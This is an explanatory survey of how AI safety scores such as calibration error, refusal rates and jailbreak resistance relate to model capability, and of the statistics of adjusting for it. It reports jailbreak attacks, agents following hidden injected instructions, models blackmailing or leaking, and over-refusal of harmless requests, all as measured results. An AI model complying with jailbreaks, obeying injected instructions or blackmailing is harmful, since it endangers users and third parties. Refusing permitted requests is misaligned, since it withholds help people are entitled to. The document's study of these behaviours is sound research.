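Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the Brier score and RMS calibration error correlate with accuracy on the same questions. They reversed both metrics so that a higher score meant better calibration. Across chat models tested on the knowledge exam MMLU, the correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. Across image classifiers tested on ImageNet, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

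They conclude that the Brier score is highly misleading for comparing different models. It can still work for comparing ways of adjusting one model's confidence, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

They also say that the results did not change significantly with the dataset. That is true of the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy was at least 83.4% in every case, but the correlations for RMS calibration error vary a good deal.

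| Questions | Base models | Chat models | Chat models after temperature tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.5% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 31.9% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 41.2% | 38.6% | 31.0% |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, and two of these are above that. Temperature tuning rescales a model's probabilities with a single number to correct its overall confidence. It removed most of the correlation on MMLU and PIQA, so general overconfidence may have caused much of it there.

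Chat training made calibration worse, with RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. The correlation between this error and accuracy on MMLU stayed low. A model's calibration may therefore depend more on how developers train it after pretraining than on how capable it is.

### Confidence in a meaning

These studies used multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it gives to one option. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence in the meaning instead. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 as the model's confidence. If 35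 of the answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

More than 650 evaluations covered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning step by step.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, which rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities to text. Suppose a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time. It could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from those answers, and they argue that training usually makes such easy improvements. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing.

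A model that reasons step by step often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8k's school problems, for instance, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

Many chat models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that training on people's preferences between answers contributes to this. The base version and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version further trained on preferences. Preference training does not reward accurate probabilities in the way that pretraining does.

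Nakkiran and colleagues also plotted calibration error against accuracy and found no correlation among base models that answered directly. These models had little calibration error, so there was little for accuracy to explain. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that base models become better calibrated with size, so the result may not apply to other kinds of confidence. In the overconfident settings, where calibration error cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation beyond what follows from that ceiling.

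### Why the ceiling alone can create a trend

No model can be more than 100% confident. If an overconfident model is right on 20% of the questions, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 80 points. If it is right on 90%, the most it can be off by is 10 points. (RMS calibration error can exceed this ceiling in unusual cases, but it does not for any of the models below.)

Suppose every model's calibration error is 80% of its ceiling, the largest error its accuracy allows. A model with 10% accuracy then has an error of 72 points, one with 50% accuracy has 40, and one with 90% accuracy has 8. Calibration seems to improve greatly with capability, although every model is equally overconfident relative to its ceiling. Even if each model's error were a random amount between zero and its ceiling, weak models would have larger errors on average because their ceilings are higher.

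Humanity's Last Exam is a good place to look for this effect. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, and human reviewers considered each one only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Models give a confidence with each answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists accuracy and RMS calibration error for 53 models, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between the two. Dividing each error by the model's ceiling weakens the correlation to −0.33.

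The straight line that best fits the 53 models is

expected calibration error = 83.7 − 1.02 × accuracy.

If every model stated 84% confidence on every question, the line would be almost the same, because each extra point of accuracy would remove a point of calibration error. The table applies the line to five of the models. A positive residual means worse calibration than expected from the model's accuracy.

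| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling | Error as share of ceiling | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 95.6 | 84% | +1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 | 89% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 | 74% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 | 68% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 | 95% | +15 |

Gemini is almost as overconfident as a model with its accuracy can be, and it has the worst residual of the five, even though its calibration error is 29 points lower than Nova Pro's. Another model on the leaderboard has nearly the same accuracy as Gemini (46.5%) but a calibration error of only 20, so high accuracy and good calibration don't always go together on this exam.

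Correcting the questions can lower calibration error even if the model stays the same. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the exam and revised some of its items. On the revised items, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. The ceiling on that error fell from 81 to 51, so the error was about nine tenths of the ceiling both before and after.

The effect also matters for public safety rankings. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety, which averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. A new model could therefore look less risky on that test just by answering more questions correctly.

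### The same model on different tests

A model's calibration can also vary greatly between tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by agents, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. This 16-point gap is close to 18 points, the largest possible at that accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

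*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol did much better at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, and that its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Most of the models from a month earlier were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence, for instance, averaged 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%.

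*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found a similar contrast between two kinds of question. GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error of only 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms, but no model had an error below 0.16 when judging whether a future advance was feasible. A good residual on one of these tests would therefore be weak evidence that a model is well calibrated in general.

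### What calibration error leaves out

A model can have zero calibration error and still give useless confidence figures. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model how likely it was to settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its average answer was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

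Yet the probabilities contained some information. In about 71% of all pairs of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one the higher probability. If it had answered 10.3% for every conjecture, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.09, but its answers would not have helped anyone decide which conjecture to try first.

This ability to tell likely successes from likely failures does not always improve along with calibration. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests AI agents, reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but this ability has improved on only some benchmarks.

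Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, propose a metric that keeps this ability in the score and removes a different term. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the model's confidence on each question with its success rate μ over many tries. They show that

average of (c − μ)² = expected Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ).

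The subtracted term is the variance that comes from random differences between tries.

Suppose one model solves every question on 60% of its tries, and another always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. If both state 60% confidence on every question, both have a Brier score of 0.24 and a calibration error of zero. Under the new metric, the first model gets a perfect score of 0, while the second still gets 0.24 because it states the same confidence on questions it always solves and questions it never solves. The metric's disadvantage is that estimating μ requires many answers to each question.

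A metric with "calibration" in its name can still include accuracy. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used trivia questions whose clues gradually get easier. Before adjusting for how early people answered, its measure averages g × c, where g is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. Models A and B, both perfectly calibrated, would average 0.12 and 0.72. A model can get the best possible value only by always being right and fully confident, so the measure mixes knowledge with calibration, as the Brier score does.

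### Removing capability by design or by subtraction

The main alternative to a residual is a metric that excludes capability by construction. Ren and colleagues hold up RMS calibration error as the example to follow, because it is essentially the Brier score without the refinement term. MASK, which checks a model's statements against its beliefs, is another such metric. These metrics need no reference set and avoid the noise from fitting a line.

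Ren and colleagues expect researchers to stop following any convention of adjusting scores, as happened in research on corrupted images. If a safety metric rises with capability and becomes popular, developers will be tempted to raise it the easiest way, by building a more capable model.

Their example of the lapse is the CLIP paper, which is an odd choice because it did report effective robustness. They also mention that researchers who study the detection of unfamiliar images still commonly follow the convention of comparing methods on the same model. The history therefore gives some reason to doubt conventions, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

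A metric whose formula excludes capability can still correlate with it, even when used as intended. RMS calibration error has a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the sign reversed so that higher means better calibrated, the correlation is 86%. Dropping the refinement term removes accuracy from the formula, but accuracy still limits how overconfident a model can be. The two tests also differ in their models and in how they measure confidence, so a low correlation on one test does not justify skipping the check on another.

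If the check shows a strong link, one can divide the calibration error by 1 − accuracy, but this has problems. 1 − accuracy is the ceiling on the error only for overconfident models. The ratio also becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100%. At 98% accuracy, a calibration error of one percentage point is half the ceiling.

Subtracting a trend line has a similar problem with strong models. The line fitted to Humanity's Last Exam predicts a calibration error of about −13 for a model with 95% accuracy, but calibration error cannot be negative. A model that always stated 84% confidence would have an error of 11 at that accuracy, because it would be underconfident. The trend must therefore level off or turn upward before models reach 95% accuracy.

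Calibration errors can be compared directly, without either correction, when models have nearly equal accuracy. For example, the two models with about 46% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam have calibration errors of 20 and 51.

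## Refusal: why one trend line is not enough

A chatbot can err by answering a harmful request or by declining a harmless one that looks harmful (over-refusal). HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, measures only whether a model answers them, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score and be useless. OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, measures only over-refusal, and the same model would score zero on it.

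A capability-adjusted score based on HarmBench alone also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, as in the earlier example of a model trained to refuse more of everything.

### How little capability predicts about jailbreaks

Ren and colleagues tested chat models on HarmBench requests combined with three types of jailbreak. A model's score was the share of attacks that failed, so a negative correlation with capability means more capable models tended to resist a smaller share of attacks.

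| Type of attack | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute | Variation in ranks that capability explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% | 10% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% | 18% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% | 8% |

Ren and colleagues call all three correlations low, although TAP's slightly exceeds their own 40% limit in magnitude. Subtracting such a weak trend leaves mostly the same models at the top. If one fits a line to the ranks, the residuals correlate with the unadjusted ranks at 0.90 to 0.96.

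Other tests of resistance to adversarial text gave very different figures. ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool earlier language models, had a correlation of +81.5% with capability. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and reworded sentences to ordinary language tasks, had one of +65.5%. These tests measure whether a model still understands a difficult text, while the jailbreak tests measure whether it still refuses. (Image classifiers show a similar contrast between naturally difficult photographs and deliberately altered ones.)

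### Whether newer models have reversed the trend

In some recent results, by contrast, jailbreaks succeed less often on larger models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

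Size predicted jailbreak success less reliably across model families. Of the jailbreaks, 25.4% succeeded against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. That is less than half the rate for a Llama model of similar size. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, and 41.0% succeeded against it. Pal ran the smallest models locally in compressed form and the largest through online services, so some of the difference between them may come from how they were run.

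Earlier studies that Pal reviews disagree about how model size relates to robustness, even within a single family. HarmBench found no link between the two within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. But in a group of models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of GCG attacks rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

Low capability can also protect a model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the full Llama 3 model with versions that answer from an earlier layer. The version that used the earliest layer was the least capable and the hardest to jailbreak. The researchers attribute its resistance to its limited ability to follow instructions, not to a separate safety mechanism.

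The sign of the relationship is therefore unsettled. It was mildly negative in Ren and colleagues' 2024 data, and Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) in models from 2024–25. In Pal's two families the larger models clearly do better, but Pal measured size rather than a general capability score, and the larger models may also have had more safety training.

A model's behaviour on plain requests predicts its resistance to jailbreaks much better than its size does. On logit axes, the success rates of Pal's 12 models for plain and jailbroken requests lie close to a straight line, with an R² of about 0.96 calculated from the published rates. This relationship resembles accuracy-on-the-line more closely than a capability trend does, because both axes measure responses to the same requests and only the wording around them changes.

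Residuals from this line measure whether a model withstands jailbreaks better than its behaviour on plain requests would suggest. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 70.8% of the jailbreaks, while the line predicts about 59%. Phi-3.5-mini complied with 25.4%, while the line predicts about 30%. These figures are rough because the line is fitted to only 12 models, and the best of them answered only about seven of the 400 plain requests, so a few errors by the automatic judge would change the figures noticeably.

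### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

All of these results concern harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined how such results relate to over-refusal and truthfulness, using answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items in total.

They analysed the answers with item response theory, which test designers use for admission exams. Its two-parameter version applies to single items the formula that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks. The probability that a model gives the answer a benchmark rewards is

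P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a, the steepness of the logistic curve σ, is its discrimination.

Discrimination determines how much an answer reveals about the model. If an item has a = 3, a model one unit below its difficulty gives the rewarded answer 5% of the time, and a model one unit above gives it 95% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so a single answer barely distinguishes the two models. A simpler version of the theory gives every item the same discrimination, but it fitted these data badly because discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

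"Ability" here means only a tendency to give the rewarded answer, which is a refusal on HarmBench and a helpful reply on OR-Bench-Hard.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis estimates a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

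| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in much the same way. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones.

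The truthfulness and refusal-strictness factors were nearly uncorrelated (0.01), but individual benchmarks from the two factors can still be negatively correlated, as AHB and TruthfulQA were (−0.56). The factor names are the researchers' interpretations. Do-Not-Answer is grouped with TruthfulQA, for example, which is odd because it consists of requests that a model should decline.

The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. Contextual harm correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, and one statistical criterion favoured a two-factor solution when the researchers analysed the items directly. All the analyses rejected a single factor.

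This matters when averaging several safety benchmarks before fitting a trend line. The average correlation between HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, so their scores partly cancel in a plain average. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the average correlation to 0.78 and makes the combined score consistent, but the score then measures strictness, so a high value is no longer clearly good.

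### How an instruction can move a model above the line

A model can become stricter without new training. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling models they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units.

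The researchers also checked for implausible patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. This check flagged only 35% of these runs, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Since the instruction doesn't make the model more capable, its expected safety score stays the same, and the whole increase in its actual score would appear in its capability-adjusted score.

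### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

One alternative is to score harmful and harmless requests together, using signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the theory's basic picture, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the signal is harm. Suppose the apparent harmfulness of requests follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another, with the same spread but a higher centre, for harmful ones. The model refuses whenever a request's apparent harmfulness exceeds its threshold.

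Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

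Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured both quantities in 13 models under many system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average threshold was 0.30 under the first kind of prompt and 0.55 under the second. For a model with a sensitivity of 2.4, lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

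As the prompts became more explicit, average sensitivity stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, while the threshold kept falling. This suggests that sensitivity, which differed greatly between models, is a more stable property of a model than its threshold. The estimates for the three strongest models are less reliable, because each of them answered only 28 to 30 different requests.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the reference models refuse 84% of harmful requests on average, whatever their capability, but that their sensitivity rises with capability:

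expected d′ = 0.5 + 0.025 × capability.

A model with a capability of 60 should then have a sensitivity of 2.0, and one with a capability of 80 should have 2.5. The table compares each model's residual from the flat line for harmful requests with its residual for sensitivity.

| Model | Capability | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Residual, harmful only | Sensitivity d′ | Residual, sensitivity | Threshold c |
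|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 60 | 84% | 16% | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 60 | 93% | 31% | +9 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Discerning | 60 | 84% | 2% | 0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Capable and strict | 80 | 94% | 27% | +10 | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 60 | 99% | 91% | +15 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The model that refuses nearly everything has the best residual when only harmful requests are counted, and the discerning model looks no better than the typical one. Sensitivity, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, is highest for the discerning model and lowest for the one that refuses nearly everything. The strict model has the same sensitivity as the typical model. It refuses 9 percentage points more of the harmful requests only because its threshold for refusing is lower, and it also wrongly refuses nearly twice as many harmless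 ones.

The more capable model refuses more harmful requests than the typical model and has a higher sensitivity. But its sensitivity is 0.3 below what the line predicts for its capability. A buyer might reasonably prefer it anyway, perhaps with a higher threshold.

In this scheme, only sensitivity needs adjusting for capability. Distinguishing a question about a poison's antidote from a request for help poisoning someone takes understanding, which a more capable model should have more of. The threshold is more like a policy choice, and the best setting depends on who uses the model and how harmful each kind of mistake is. For example, if 1% of requests are harmful, a threshold at the midpoint (c = 0) minimises the total harm from mistakes only if answering one harmful request is as bad as declining 99 harmless ones. If it is worse, the threshold should be lower. It therefore makes more sense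 to report c unadjusted, next to the adjusted sensitivity.

Gupta and Tanwisuth did not compare sensitivity with a capability score, so the rising line in the example is a guess, and the real line could be flat.

The method also has limits. Sensitivity depends on the requests, since any model can tell a cake recipe from a bomb recipe, so two models are comparable only if they answered the same ones. The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread and that every reply is either a refusal or not. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question, or a safe alternative to a harmful request, as a failure to refuse, although either may be the best reply.

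Measuring sensitivity under jailbreaks would require also putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak prompts. Otherwise a model that refused anything in a suspicious format would seem to recognise harm perfectly.

### When refusal scores reach the ceiling

A residual also becomes hard to interpret when models get perfect scores. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, scoring a refusal as 1, a partial or evasive reply as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5).

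The perfect scores don't measure how the two models behave, because moderation filters on their developers' interfaces blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters may protect the public, but a trend line that relates these scores to the models' capability mixes two different systems, the filter and the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block, so nobody can calculate a sensitivity from its results.

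Even without filters, a ceiling on scores distorts residuals. Suppose a trend line predicts 0.80 for one model and 0.90 for a more capable one, and both score 1.00. Their residuals are +0.20 and +0.10, so the less capable model looks better. Because their scores are the same, the gap between the residuals comes entirely from the slope of the line.

Many models score close to the maximum on older benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of human-written adversarial prompts, and 19 did so on HarmBench.

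Item response theory can spread these models out again. On Anthropic Red Team, the ability estimates of the 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The formula gives more weight to items that separate safer from less safe models, so two models with similar scores can get quite different estimates. But the differences near the top depend on very few answers. The benchmark has 1,000 items, so a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe replies and 0.999 means one. If a model gives no unsafe replies, its answers set no upper limit on its ability, and the estimate depends on the researchers' prior assumptions.

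Sensitivity has the same problem, because the probit of 100% is infinite. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A model that refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test gets a corrected probit of 2.3, and one that refuses all 400 in a longer test gets 3.0. If both models refused the same share of harmless requests, the second would seem more sensitive only because its test was longer.

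Harder requests would restore some of the differences, at least for a while. Evaluators could also measure the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards, which has no upper limit. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and reported that one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

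## How measurement error and small model samples distort a residual

Researchers usually calculate capability-adjusted scores as if a model's test results were exact and the trend line were known. But a model would score slightly differently on another set of questions, and a line fitted to twenty models can move noticeably when one is removed. Adding more models makes the line steadier but doesn't reduce the noise in each model's test results.

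### Why noise in the capability score flattens the line

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The rest is noise, for instance from the choice of questions. If a test has a reliability of 0.8, scores on two equally good versions of it with different questions should correlate at about 0.8.

Let T be a model's true capability, in standard deviations from the average model. Suppose safety, also in standard deviations, rises by 0.8 for each unit of T. Researchers observe only X = T + e, where e is noise unrelated to capability or safety. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, X has a variance of 1.25 and a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.8.

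The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of safety and X divided by the variance of X. Noise leaves the covariance at 0.8 but increases the variance, so

fitted slope = 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64.

In general, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the capability score.

If a model's true capability is two standard deviations above average and its safety is exactly what that capability implies, its safety is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. Measurement error flattens the fitted line, which predicts only 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. The model therefore gets, on average, a residual of +0.32 that comes entirely from its capability. A model equally far below average gets −0.32. If safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these residuals are 3.2 points in each direction. Where safety falls as capability rises, the signs reverse, so more capable models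 get negative residuals.

Noise in the safety score scatters the points but doesn't flatten the line. One can undo the flattening caused by noise in the capability score by dividing the fitted slope by that score's reliability (0.64/0.8 = 0.8), provided the reliability is well estimated. This corrects the line but not the individual scores. If noise makes a model's capability score half a unit too low, its expected safety is still 0.4 too low.

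The same problem affects partial correlations. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation was still 0.33. A false link like this appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeats.

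More data makes such false findings more likely, because even a small leftover effect can be statistically significant in a large sample. At a reliability of 0.4, the error rate in Westfall and Yarkoni's analysis was 12% with 30 observations and 76% with 30,000, although the underlying correlations were much weaker in the larger sample.

The reliability of a capability score that averages n benchmarks is about nc / (1 + (n − 1)c), where c is the benchmarks' average correlation with one another. The 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues combined had an average correlation of 67.5%, which gives a reliability of 0.96. A score built from two such benchmarks would have a reliability of 0.81, close to the example above. Both figures are probably too high, because the formula counts anything the benchmarks share as capability, including leaked test questions.

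### How precise the two tests must be

The noise in both tests also ends up in the residual. Suppose the observed safety score Y and capability score X each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. The residual is then Y − rX, and its variance is 1 − r². Let r_yy and r_xx be the reliabilities of the two scores. Noise in Y contributes 1 − r_yy to the residual's variance. Noise in X contributes r²(1 − r_xx), because the line multiplies X by r. If the two kinds of noise are independent,

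reliability of the residual = 1 − [(1 − r_yy) + r²(1 − r_xx)] / (1 − r²).

With both reliabilities at 0.95 and a correlation of 0.81, about what Ren and colleagues found for TruthfulQA, the residual's reliability is 1 − 0.083/0.344 = 0.76. With a correlation of 0.90, it is 1 − 0.091/0.190 = 0.52. The noise variance (the numerator) hardly changes, but the higher correlation leaves less real variation in the residual.

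| Correlation r | Residual's reliability, both tests at 0.90 | Both at 0.95 | Both at 0.98 | Residual's correlation with the raw safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

If safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation in the middle column of the bottom row is 3.2 points for the real differences between residuals and 3.0 points for the noise. A model that is exactly as safe as expected would get a residual more than 5.9 points above or below zero about one time in twenty.

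Psychologists have found this problem in real data. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, Khng and Lee (2014) timed 178 students as they counted symbols on a screen, which is harder when the symbols are misleading digits, such as three 2s. Khng and Lee measured the ability to ignore the digits with a residual, each student's time on misleading screens minus the time predicted from easier ones. The times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but times on the misleading and easier screens were correlated at 0.89 and 0.92, and the residuals had reliabilities of only 0.25 and 0.05. The formula gives 0.22 and 0.03 from the rounded figures.

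A residual can be reliable when both measures are reliable and only moderately correlated. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, two rounds of a questionnaire about dwelling on negative thoughts had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 and a correlation of 0.55, and the residual's reliability was 0.90.

When the line fits loosely, as with the jailbreak scores, the adjustment changes little. The last column of the table gives the residual's correlation with the raw score, which is √(1 − r²). *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in research on Alzheimer's disease, where some researchers call people resilient if their memory is better than their brain scans predict. Among 839 older adults, memory correlated at 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a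 brain region important for memory. The residual correlated at 0.83 with memory itself, so the people counted as resilient were mostly those with good memories.

A residual can be highly reliable without measuring safety. Reliability only means that repeating the tests would give similar results, and the +0.32 residual caused by a flattened line would recur every time.

### An audit of agent-safety tests

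*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, shows these problems in real safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety test in place of another. They ran the official versions of four tests on up to 22 models, released in 2024–25 by nine developers. In R-Judge, models label 571 records of agents' behaviour, and in AgentHarm, they attempt harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

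Only five models completed AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings from the other three tests using the 18 models those tests had in common. Their comparisons with capability and with other measures of behaviour use 19 to 21 models.

Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from the science exam GPQA Diamond. They ran both exams themselves, with the same questions for every model, instead of using developers' published scores. They then adjusted for capability using rank residuals.

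No adjustment could have fixed R-Judge's headline metric, an F1 score (a different measure from the one SQuAD uses) that combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, so that model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Because F1 also rises with capability (its correlation with MMLU was 0.76), a weak model that always answered "unsafe" would probably score well above the trend line.

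The tests also ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, the lowest share. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak agent can score well on it.

Two early patterns disappeared as Wang and colleagues added models. Among the first seven models, R-Judge specificity (the share of safe records labelled safe) had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm safety, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Specificity's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

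The next table shows how the tests relate to three other measures of behaviour. The bottom three rows are partial correlations, adjusted for capability.

| | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
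| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance is clearly distinguishable from chance. Capability left over after the adjustment can't explain much of it, since capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak resistance. Blanket refusal is also unlikely to explain it, because AgentHarm safety had no correlation with over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01), though only 17 models were scored on both.

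The correlation of +0.72 excludes two models that had no valid AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for these models, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78.

An appendix estimates each test's reliability by repeatedly splitting its items into halves and comparing the models' scores on the two halves. Reliability was 0.96 or higher for every test with many items, including both exams. It was 0.70 for blackmail and leaks, which had only two scenarios to compare.

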